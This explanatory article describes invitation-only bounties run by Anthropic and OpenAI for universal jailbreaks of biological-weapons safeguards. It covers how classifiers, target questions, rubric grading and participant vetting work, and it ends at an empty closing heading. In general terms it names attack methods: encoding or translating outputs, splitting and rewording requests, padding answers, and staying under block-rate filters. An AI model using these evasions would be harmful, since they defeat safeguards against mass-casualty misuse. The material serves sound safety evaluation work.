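# Invitation-only bounties for universal jailbreaks of AI models

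## What the bounties are and which ones have been run

In a universal-jailbreak bounty, an AI developer pays selected outside researchers to look for one method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions. The questions concern weapons, mainly biological ones. Participants are called red teamers because they attack the system with its owner's permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced such a program in August 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened its own in July 2025, and both companies have since moved to standing programs. Top rewards have ranged from $15,000 to $50,000.

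### Jailbreaks and what makes one universal

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, and many add separate software that blocks such requests or the answers to them. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give an answer these safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks depend on the wording of one question or on one invented situation, and they fail when the user asks something else. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the rules of its current program, describes a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably draws out forbidden responses whatever the prompt.

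Nobody can test a method on every possible prompt, so each program has a short list of harmful questions, called the target questions. A method counts as universal if it gets the model to answer enough of them. In Anthropic's 2024 announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the threshold was "a defined number of specific harmful questions". OpenAI has asked for a single prompt that gets answers to all of its questions, ten in its earlier programs and five in 2026.

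The bounties focus on universal jailbreaks because someone using a model to cause mass harm would need its help many times. Producing a biological weapon is a long process, and a novice would keep returning to the model with new questions and failed attempts. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, defines universal jailbreaks as those that let someone carry out harmful processes "that require many model interactions". He contrasts them with one-off cases in which a model produces something toxic. Suppose a process requires twenty answers, the user gets one try per question, and each success is independent. A jailbreak that works on 80 percent of questions would have about a 1 percent chance of obtaining all twenty answers, compared with about 82 percent for one that works on 99 percent of questions. Real users can try again,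 so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates of actual risk.

Accuracy matters as much as getting a reply at all. If only four of ten answers are right, a novice still needs an expert to identify them. In a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in the summer of 2026, Anthropic gives a technique a lower score for how much it helps an attacker if only some of its many outputs work, because the attacker has to judge which ones do.

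*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers should reward vulnerabilities that work rarely or in a single scenario, as well as broad and reliable ones, because a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt if the model were capable enough to give substantial help. The strength of this objection depends on the field. Where causing harm takes many correct steps, one answer usually leaves most of them undone, although it could still solve the hardest one. In cybersecurity, a single output can be all an attacker needs. Anthropic's draft scale accounts for this by letting the company raise a rating when a narrow or unreliable technique turns up a new critical flaw in widely used software.

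Universal jailbreaks exist even for new, capable models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of them in two out of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. The article also mentions a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, to assist with cyberattacks.

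### The safeguards under test

In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model itself until it declines certain requests. A safeguard classifier is a separate model, or a detector that reads the main model's internal state, whose only task is to catch harmful requests or answers. An input classifier examines the user's message, and an output classifier examines the reply as the main model generates it. If either one flags something, the system withholds the answer, even if the main model is partway through producing it. SecurityWeek noted in its coverage of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, that overcoming the model's refusals does not switch off the classifiers, because they are separate.

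An attacker facing such a system needs a single method that gets the main model to comply and avoids triggering the classifier. The answer must also be useful, and a question disguised well enough to get past the classifier may be so distorted that the main model answers it badly.

Anthropic calls its classifiers for this purpose Constitutional Classifiers. The company writes rules about allowed and forbidden content, generates synthetic examples from those rules, and trains the classifiers on the examples. Anthropic (2025) describes the classifiers as narrowly focused on guarding against jailbreaks that could draw out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They are part of the protections Anthropic needs for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the tier of its safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards against misuse for CBRN weapons and against theft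 of the model.

Blocking nearly every request would stop nearly every jailbreak but make the product useless, so the refusal rate, the share of ordinary user traffic that the safeguards block, limits how strict a classifier can be. Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that they block anyway. Widening the band catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more legitimate users. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

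Anthropic lists classifiers as one of several layers of defense, along with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which is the review of traffic after the fact. Its standing bounty covers jailbreaks that get past the Constitutional Classifiers, but a stated aim is also to test whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks. Since its second program, OpenAI has required participants to get their answers "without prompting moderation", so an attack that gets the answers but triggers moderation does not meet the challenge.

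### How they differ from ordinary bug bounties

A bug bounty, common in computer security, is a standing offer of money for reports of flaws in a product. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, which broke the news of the 2024 program, gives the usual reasons for offering bounties: a company learns of bugs that its own staff missed, and hackers have a motive to report flaws instead of exploiting them. Many companies, including Anthropic, run their bounties through HackerOne, a platform that connects them with security researchers.

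An ordinary bounty suits faults in code. For instance, a researcher finds that one user can open another user's files, and writes down the steps. An engineer repeats the steps and fixes the fault. Anthropic's security bounty follows this routine, so a report must be detailed enough to reproduce the issue and should normally cover one vulnerability. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI's general program for safety flaws similarly requires a flaw to have a clear set of recommended remedies, because the company wants to reward bug fixes, not suggestions for general improvement.

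Jailbreaks don't fit this routine well. The fault is in behavior the model learned in training, so there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct, and blocking one phrasing can leave many others that still work. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios in 2024 that many developers' bounty programs specifically excluded jailbreaks, and that people in the field broadly recognized every deployed model as "jailbreakable to some extent". A company that offered a fixed sum for each jailbreak would have been paying for something it already knew was common. Universal jailbreaks are rare enough to be worth paying for. In Axios' example, Anthropic would not have accepted a single unrepeatable case of a model printing credit card details.

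OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for other AI-specific problems, such as third-party prompt injection (in which an attacker plants text that hijacks somebody else's AI agent), leaks of proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. For jailbreaks, OpenAI refers researchers to private campaigns that it runs from time to time on particular types of harm, such as biological risk in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

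Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who takes part in their jailbreak programs, from applicants and researchers they already know, whereas anyone may report to a public bounty. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limited participation so that it could give participants timely feedback.

Finally, judging whether a jailbreak has succeeded is harder than confirming a software flaw that lets one user open another's files. A model's answer to a question about pathogens may look alarming but be wrong, or be correct but no more detailed than a textbook. After Anthropic launched Fable 5, a researcher claimed to have broken its safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that the company examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, which is a reason to set the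 questions and the scoring before anyone starts. In its standing program, Anthropic scores submitted answers for detail and accuracy against a rubric, a list of the points a full answer would contain.

### The programs since 2024

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty program for universal jailbreaks. It already had an invitation-only bounty with HackerOne for safety problems in its released models, but the new program gave participants access to a safeguard system that the company had not yet deployed. Applications closed on 16 August, and Anthropic planned to contact the chosen researchers in the autumn.

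A short second program followed in May 2025. Participants attacked an updated, still unreleased version of the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May. Researchers from the 2024 program took part from the start, and new ones could apply. On 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to another program, on the new Claude Opus 4, and that program has since become ongoing. By March 2026 participants could submit reports at any time and test the safeguards live on the company's most advanced model. Anthropic still occasionally tests unreleased classifiers within the program.

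OpenAI began with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT already in public use that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI announced the bounty on 17 July 2025, and testing started on 29 July. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the format for GPT-5, with applications from 25 August to 15 September and testing from 16 September. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was limited to GPT-5.5 inside Codex Desktop, the company's application for programming work. Cyber Security News (2026) gives the testing period as 28 April to 27 July. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model with added safeguards at about the same time as the bounty.

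On 9 July, before that period ended, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become an ongoing private program, starting with GPT-5.6. OpenAI tells participating researchers directly when the scope changes, so outsiders may not know which model is being tested at a given time.

| Start | Developer | Model tested | Safeguards already deployed? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Not named in the announcement | No | Closed |
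| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | Closed on 18 May 2025 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, later the company's most advanced model | Yes, with occasional tests of unreleased classifiers | Standing program, open in March 2026 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Yes | Closed |
| August–September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Yes | Closed |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Yes | Testing period ended on 27 July 2026 |
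| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 first, later models to follow | Not stated in the announcement | Standing program, open in July 2026 |

The bounties have narrowed in subject. Anthropic named both CBRN and cybersecurity in its 2024 announcement, but its May 2025 program covered only CBRN, and its standing program covers biological threats. OpenAI's ten questions in 2025 covered biology and chemistry, and its five questions in 2026 cover biology. Findings from the recent programs are therefore evidence about biological safeguards and may not apply to classifiers for other fields.

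When researchers test a system before release, the developer can fix a flaw or hold the system back before the public can exploit it. A bounty on a live product tests the system people actually use, including any weaknesses introduced after launch. However, the public could already have exploited any serious flaw it finds, and still can until the developer fixes it.

### Cybersecurity jailbreaks and other developers

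Anthropic's bounties covered cybersecurity again in 2026, in a different form. SecurityWeek reports that an external bug bounty before the June launch of Fable 5 ran to more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. The published account does not give the entry terms, so the program is not in the table.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June after learning of the Amazon report. AI Frontiers describes the method as an alleged narrow jailbreak, so it might have earned nothing in a bounty for universal ones.

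Quartz (2026) reported that when Anthropic made the model available again at the start of July, it also announced a HackerOne program where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal calls this a bug bounty in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) but gives no payment amounts. Anthropic's own announcement doesn't mention payment or a selection of participants. The program is best understood as a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, broad or narrow, rather than another closed bounty with a set of target questions.

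As of November 2026, no closed universal-jailbreak bounty is publicly known at Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, though the evidence is uneven. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists no such program at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Google paid for reports of certain kinds of abuse, such as model theft, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta limited its rewards to privacy and security problems. The comparison did not include Microsoft. Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. This one records only unpaid early access at OpenAI, which announced its first biology bounty that same month. The 2026 forum post on safety bounties found that Google still declined to reward people for getting a model to produce forbidden content. None of these sources would include a program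 that a company never announced.

Two newer offers, from the autumn of 2026, only loosely resemble the closed bounties. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an arena with $300,000 in prize money for tactics that jailbreak models from leading AI companies. An outside firm organizes the attacks, and the models come from several developers. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and planned a security sprint with outside researchers. These rewards are for ordinary security bugs, and the largest is more than three times what OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak in biology.

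## Choosing the test questions and grading the answers

Before opening a bounty, the organizer has to define "universal" as a test that a jailbreak can pass or fail. To do this, the organizer draws up a short list of questions, then decides how good an answer must be and how many answers must meet that standard.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's paper on its 2024 program, requires detail as well as breadth and accuracy, because general knowledge would not be enough for a non-expert trying to do an expert's work. A method that meets all three requirements in effect turns the guarded model into an unguarded one, so Anthropic grades submitted answers against those of a model that it trained to be helpful but did not train to refuse.

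### Choosing the questions

A target question is useful if a real attacker would need the answer. But the organizer gives the list to outsiders, and a question can itself reveal something useful, such as an obscure method or the step where most attempts fail. For the 2024 program, Anthropic wrote ten CBRN questions that were not information hazards, meaning that the questions alone revealed nothing dangerous. A question about a widely known hazard can meet this condition because the danger lies in the answer. However, the questions a sophisticated attacker would most like to ask may be ones that no organizer can safely write down, so a list of safe questions is only a stand-in for them.

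The ten questions differed greatly in difficulty. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, whereas more than 30 contained one to the easiest. If all ten questions had been like the easiest, the same safeguards would have looked far weaker. The hardest question also meant that at most four reports could have met a rule requiring passing answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that closely match realistic threats, meaning questions that malicious actors would need answered to gain real help.

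Question choice matters outside the bounties too. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, applied the same attacks to harmful requests from two public collections and used the same language model to judge the results. The target model did not refuse in 58.1 percent of cases with one collection and 42.8 percent with the other. Part of the gap arose because the collections had a different mix of subjects. Adjusting for this reduced the gap to 11.4 points, which could have been due to chance.

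Anthropic's later programs used eight questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four safeguard systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems. It gave participants the old questions and their rubrics to practice with, which improved the quality of submissions. But if individual questions vary as much as they did in 2024, some of the difference between the earlier and later systems could come from the new questions.

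In its standing program, Anthropic shares the questions only with accepted participants. Jailbreaks must be detailed as well as universal, so a method that drew only general answers from the model would not qualify. OpenAI asks for a single prompt, which must work from a clean chat.

### How Anthropic grades an answer

Anthropic published its grading procedure in 2025, including most of the instructions it gives to the language models that carry it out. First, before any participant has submitted anything, Anthropic asks an unguarded model the plain question and collects five answers.

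A language model then turns each answer into a list of topics, each with its key phrases. It groups terms that serve the same purpose, so an answer can earn the point by mentioning any one of them, but it keeps different kinds of measurement, such as temperature and duration, separate. It leaves out words from the question so that participants can't score by repeating the question, and it generally leaves out common knowledge and safety advice. One answer typically yields eight to eighteen topics.

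Next, the model merges the five lists, keeping only the topics that appear in most of the answers. The merged list is the rubric, and each topic on it is worth one point.

The unguarded answers rarely score full marks on this rubric because each omits some topics that others cover. Most contain about two thirds of the topics, and the share varies with how open-ended the question is and how sure the model is of its answer. Anthropic therefore uses the average unguarded score as the baseline.

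A submitted answer may be in another language or in code, because participants often disguise the output to get it past a classifier. For grading, one language model reads the participant's prompt and writes instructions for decoding the answer. The instructions then go to a model that is told to translate the answer without adding, removing or correcting anything. Otherwise, a capable model could fill in missing steps while decoding, and the attack would get credit for information that the target model never produced. In the 2024 program, Anthropic also asked participants to supply their own plain-language versions of their answers.

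The grading language model checks the decoded text against the rubric, marks each topic as present or absent, and gives reasons. Synonyms and closely related ideas count. In a published demonstration, the model graded a French answer directly and gave it 6 points out of 12.

Finally, Anthropic has to know that the answer is genuine. In 2024, participants had to provide the IDs of their messages. If at least two of a participant's answers reached the pass mark, Anthropic retrieved the exact prompts and replies from its logs and graded them again. Someone who had edited an answer, or written it with another tool, would have failed this check.

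HackerOne staff used Claude to grade the answers automatically. For most of the program, they told participants which answers had passed, but not the scores, and allowed one resubmission. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real attacker wouldn't get this help, since a typical user lacks the expertise to tell which answers are good.

### Where the pass marks lie

In the 2024 program, the pass mark for an answer was half the average unguarded score, rounded up to a whole point. Because an unguarded answer usually covers about two thirds of the rubric, a participant typically needed only about a third of the points.

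Anthropic has published one example with its scores. The rubric had 12 points and the unguarded answers averaged 9.2, so half the average was 4.6 and the pass mark was 5. Two submissions passed, with scores of 5 and 8, but Sharma and colleagues judged both less useful for the harmful task than an unguarded answer.

The company has also used other thresholds. Its later programs paid extra for a "strong pass", an answer with at least 75 percent of the unguarded model's score. Its automated tests of classifiers in 2025 used a lower threshold of 25 percent but added a final check by a language model. For the 2024 results, the paper also reports how many answers matched the unguarded model's level of detail. The table applies each threshold to the example.

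| Standard | Share of the average unguarded score | Points needed if the average is 9.2 | Submission scoring 5 | Submission scoring 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests (before the final check) | 25 percent | 3 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Bounty pass | 50 percent | 5 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Strong pass | 75 percent | 7 | Falls short | Meets it |
| Full match | 100 percent | 10 | Falls short | Falls short |

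The second submission earned 87 percent of the average unguarded score, so it would have been a strong pass under the later rules. Raising the pass mark therefore removes only some weak answers.

A program also needs a rule for judging an attack across the whole set of questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if, on at least six of the eight target questions, it scores at least half of what the unguarded model scores. This is less demanding than universality. An attack that scores exactly half on six questions and nothing on the other two would qualify, although it would recover only three eighths of what the unguarded model provides across the set. The lower threshold is useful for comparing safeguards, because attacks that answer every question are so rare that counting them would barely distinguish one system from another. But the count of high-risk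 vulnerabilities may include attacks that could not guide a novice through a whole process.

### Answers that collect points without being useful

The submission that scored 5 combined the replies to four prompts, and only two of the replies matched any point on the rubric. The submission that scored 8 came from a single prompt that left out the dangerous subject. Both submissions described general laboratory procedures, which share many terms with the harmful procedure. A novice could not use them because they would not know which parts apply or what to change.

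Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports of 2024 mainly used two strategies, rewording the question until it was innocuous and getting the model to write at great length. Long answers earned more points because they touched on more topics, and the grader did not deduct points for irrelevant material. They concluded that participants had mostly attacked the evaluation, which was easier to beat than the classifiers.

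Anthropic also ran a random tenth of the program's prompts on an unguarded model, and only about 16 percent produced a passing answer. Anthropic attributes the low figure to participants having reworded the questions to get around the safeguards, which changed their meaning. Some of the prompts may also have been early experiments that nobody expected to work.

Part of the weakness comes from a sensible precaution. Participants can bury a harmful answer in unrelated text, and a grader that ignored apparent padding could easily miss it. Anthropic therefore instructs the grader to read everything and give credit for relevant phrases wherever they appear.

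Anthropic's full procedure has another step that the 2024 bounty did not use. After the scoring, another language model receives the original question, the answer and the completed rubric, and checks whether the answer really addresses the question. Anthropic found that the system marked fewer harmless answers as harmful when this check was separate from the point count.

Independent research supports breaking the judgment into parts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic graders with human labels on two sets of answers, one of 400 and one of 330. The most accurate grader, JADES, divides a harmful question into smaller questions, weights them, and scores the answer on each. It wrongly passed 5.8 percent of the answers that people had judged failures in the first set and 3.9 percent in the second. The grader from JailbreakBench, a public test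 collection, gives a single verdict. In the second set, which contained no outright refusals, people had judged more than a third of the answers it passed to be failures.

A grader can also do well without structure. HarmBench, a classifier trained specifically to recognize harmful behavior, gives a single verdict, and its verdicts matched people's on 88.3 percent of the first set. The comparison may also be biased, because the developers of JADES created one of the two sets. But JADES also came first on the other set, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

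A rubric like Anthropic's, where every topic counts for one point, could be improved by using weights, as JADES does. In a long process, a few steps are usually much harder than the rest. If those steps counted for more, a participant could not pass so easily by listing routine procedures.

### Dangerous answers that score too low

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics had trouble separating harmless knowledge from information someone could act on, and could therefore flag harmless answers or miss dangerous ones. Anthropic builds the rubric from the points that five answers from an unguarded model had in common, so a dangerous answer that is correct but takes an unusual route will match few of them. If most of the five answers contain the same error, the rubric includes it too, and a submission earns a point for repeating the error and may lose one for getting it right.

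Equal points can also understate how much an answer helps someone who already knows the routine steps. That person may need help with only one step, and an answer that explains just that step in full could score 1 out of 12. This matters less for the novices the bounties focus on than for a trained person who is stuck.

The language model that grades the answers can also fail. Bin Safi had eight language models sort the same answers, 900 from each of two target models, into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. A larger model served as the reference. For one target, a small grader, Llama-3.1-8B, marked no answers as compliant, while the reference marked 128. The two still agreed on 78 percent of the answers, because most were plain refusals. The small models tended to label harmful answers as evasive, particularly when the information was presented as a story or a historical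 account.

The reference itself probably missed some compliant answers. Four people labeled a sample of the answers. For the same target, their labels implied that 28.2 percent were compliant, compared with 14.9 percent according to the reference on the same items. The size of this gap is uncertain because the sample had only 89 rated answers and people often disagreed with the reference about which answers were evasive.

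Anthropic's grader is less prone to this failure because it checks an answer point by point instead of choosing one label for the whole answer. But in any program where passing answers are rare, a grader can agree with experts almost all the time and still miss most of the passing answers. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a grader assigns each label, which takes no extra effort and would have revealed the small model's failure immediately.

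If the grader passes useless answers, the developer pays for attacks that pose little danger, but a finding that nobody answered every question becomes more convincing because the test was lenient. If the grader misses dangerous answers, that finding could be wrong.

Lenient grading also gives participants little reason to look for more detail once they have enough to earn a reward. Sharma and colleagues say that their participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. The 2024 results are therefore better evidence about attacks that reach the 50 percent mark, which participants were aiming for, than about attacks that get answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

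### How much ability a jailbroken model loses

Even a genuine answer to the right question may be worse than the model could normally give. The model has to decode the request, follow the attacker's instructions and often disguise its reply while working on the problem. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

Researchers measure how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers by using harmless questions with known answers, so that nobody has to judge dangerous material. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Without a jailbreak, the model answered 74.2 percent correctly. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output, accuracy fell to 32.3 percent and 49 percent. The lower figure is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Cunningham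 and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that adversaries could probably find others that degrade the answers less.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already found such variation. Accuracy on school mathematics dropped by up to 91 percent under one attack and did not drop under another. In the paper's tests on Llama models, accuracy did not drop less for the more capable model.

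Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They are researchers at Anthropic, and 15 of the 28 jailbreaks in their study came from the company's bounty participants. They tested five Claude models on five sets of biology and other science questions, trying ten ways of asking each question and keeping the best result for each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7 percent.

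The choice of attacks probably explains some of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the text in a code, and stronger models are better at reading codes. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode some messages that defeated Haiku 4.5, and that success at decoding correlated closely with correct answers. Keeping the best of ten attempts also lowers the measured loss, although a determined attacker would also keep the best attempt.

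The 7.7 percent figure can also mislead because it is an average over all 28 jailbreaks, most of which do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some of the elaborate codes that often did get past them reduced the models' ability by roughly a third. So for most of the attacks in the study, a user still had to choose between evading the classifier and getting a good answer.

One automated attack was an exception. It evaded the classifiers in 92 to 100 percent of trials on the three protected models, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only about 2 percent of its accuracy. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model less capable when they write a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to release.

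The loss also depends on the type of question. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, and 12 percent on a biology set that mainly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out by itself, an unguarded version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. A bounty whose questions mostly test recall may therefore overstate how well an attack would work on problems that need several steps of reasoning.

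The trend across models gives organizers a reason to keep reports that narrowly fail. A method that gets past the classifier but produces muddled answers may fall below the pass mark today, but it could produce passing answers if the developer puts the same classifier in front of a more capable model.

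## Selecting participants, giving them access and keeping findings confidential

Once the organizer has set the questions and the pass mark, it needs participants who are good enough at jailbreaking to test the safeguards properly, and whom it can trust with whatever they get out of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both take applications, admit some applicants and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The difficulty of the test depends partly on who gets in and what help they receive, and the NDA limits how much outsiders can learn about the test afterwards.

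### Anthropic's selection in 2024

Anthropic recruited almost entirely through its public announcement. In the full call, which appears in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic sought experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks in language models. It did not ask for knowledge of chemistry or biology.

About 800 people applied. The form asked about their experience with jailbreaking and included open-ended questions. Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude 3 Opus, score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. Sharma and colleagues also list applicants' available time as a criterion. Anthropic invited 405 people, made up of roughly half of the applicants and six people it found by other routes.

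The group included university professors and other academics, contractors who had red-teamed language models, and newcomers. Applicants chose one of three labels for their own experience: new, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug bounty hunter. Most invitees had jailbroken models before.

Scoring the answers with a model made it practical to review hundreds of applications, but the scores depended on what applicants wrote about themselves. An applicant could write a thoughtful answer about ethics without meaning it, or have another language model write it. Because about half of the applicants were admitted, the process probably removed careless applications more than it identified the best attackers. Admitting a broad group has an advantage, because people with different backgrounds are likely to try different methods. But as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, their participants represented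 only some of the adversaries a developer might face.

Many of those invited did little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them, or 45 percent, were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The second condition was easy to meet because the system under test would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If each request had an independent 44 percent chance of being refused, about 99 percent of people who sent 15 ordinary requests would have been blocked at least three times. The figure of 183 is therefore best read as the number of people who sent more than a handful of queries, including any who gave up after an afternoon. Anthropic estimated the hours of work separately, from usage logs and a survey.

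### OpenAI's vetted list

OpenAI invites participants from what it calls a vetted list of trusted biology red teamers and reviews applications from others. For the ChatGPT agent bounty in July 2025, it sought researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. New applicants submitted their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Their collaborators also had to have ChatGPT accounts and sign an NDA.

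By July 2026, applicants to OpenAI's standing program had to give only their name, affiliation and experience. Those who had applied to the GPT-5.5 bounty did not have to apply again, and those who missed the first group could still get into a later one. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements how someone gets onto the vetted list, how many people are on it or how it chooses among new applicants.

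Specialists in biology are better able than general jailbreakers to reword a question without losing its scientific meaning and to tell whether the answer is right. In Anthropic's 2024 program, participants often reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer useful. Novices, who are the bounties' main concern, would have the same difficulty, so a system that withstands specialists has some margin of safety against novices.

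However, knowing biology does not make someone good at evading classifiers. Some of the best jailbreakers may be hobbyists with no affiliation or track record to cite in an application, so a list of trusted names is likely to miss them.

Anthropic tried open recruitment in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge that ran from 3 to 10 February and had eight levels, each with a question on a CBRN topic. It drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams earned rewards, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. A week of public access can therefore be enough to find a universal jailbreak, but this result doesn't prove that open recruitment works better, because the questions and rules differed from those of the 2024 program.

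In its 2024 call, Anthropic described invitation-only access as a first phase that would let it refine its processes and respond to submissions promptly. It planned to open the initiative more broadly later. Its standing program now accepts applications at any time, but applicants still need Anthropic's approval to join.

### What participants have to work with

An ordinary attacker has to guess how the safeguards work and whether an answer is any good. Bounty participants get help with both, which makes the bounty a harder test of the safeguards.

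In 2024, Anthropic told participants how the system was built. They knew that one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, so they could plan separately for each. An outsider would have had to infer this from the pattern of refusals. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows the design, because a defense that depends on secrecy fails when the design leaks. Anthropic has since published the general design of its classifiers, leaving out some details for security reasons, so a real attacker now has some of the same information.

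In 2024, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, so they could concentrate on the questions where their method had failed. But they could also learn what the grader accepted. Someone who saw that a long, vague answer had passed had a reason to submit more like it. Anthropic received 113 reports, and resubmissions replaced only two of them. Participants may therefore have made little use of the second chance, although some could have revised an answer without filing a new report.

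Anthropic gave participants practice questions and rubrics before testing the last two systems in its 2026 paper. Cunningham and colleagues found that these also made the reports easier to evaluate. With a rubric, a participant can check a draft answer for missing detail before submitting it, but participants may again aim for the grader's key terms instead of usable instructions. Anthropic also clarified its definition of a universal jailbreak to emphasize detailed answers that someone could act on.

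A rubric is also sensitive, because it contains some of the information the safeguards are meant to protect. Sharing it would be hard to justify in a bounty open to everyone.

At the same time, Anthropic stopped giving participants credits for its API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Credits run out, and participants can spend them on other work. Anthropic instead provided a model alias, a special name that participants enter in a request to use the guarded model for free. Cunningham and colleagues say that this made testing easier and prevented misuse of the platform.

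Free queries help most with methods that require many attempts, which an ordinary attacker would have to pay for. Participants also have permission to keep trying, whereas a member of the public who repeatedly triggers blocks on weapons questions risks losing their account.

In Anthropic's standing program, the alias points to the live model and classifiers, which Anthropic updates over time. An update may break an attack that a participant spent weeks developing, and reports from different months may concern different systems.

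This help cannot make up for a lack of time, skill or tools. In the bounty on the third of the four systems, no participant found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss attacks that a more expert or better-equipped group would find.

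### Keeping other uses out of the results

Free access to a leading model is worth money, and some people may join a bounty mainly to get it. Anthropic's standing program requires participants to open their account with their HackerOne email alias, which should help Anthropic separate their traffic from that of ordinary customers. They may use the alias only for authorized red teaming.

Participants who use their access for other work can also distort the results. Anthropic compares safeguard systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. Suppose participants find two such vulnerabilities in 200,000 queries, a rate of 0.01 per thousand. If others send another 100,000 queries for their own programming work, the rate falls by a third, to 0.0067, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

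To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues count only queries from users who had more than 5 percent of their queries blocked. The four systems refused less than 0.1 percent of ordinary traffic, so a participant who used the alias only for everyday work would normally fall far below the threshold.

The filter is crude because it includes or excludes all of a user's queries. If the classifiers block 6 percent of someone's queries, all of that person's queries count, even if most were unrelated to the bounty, but if they block 4 percent, none count, even if every one was part of an attack. The total could therefore omit the queries of a skilled attacker who tests harmless fragments first and seldom triggers the classifiers. If Anthropic still counts the vulnerabilities that attacker finds, the system will look weaker than it is.

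The share of blocked queries also depends on the system. A weaker classifier blocks fewer attacks, so the same person might fall below 5 percent on one system and above it on another. Small differences between two systems' rates are therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

### What participants may disclose

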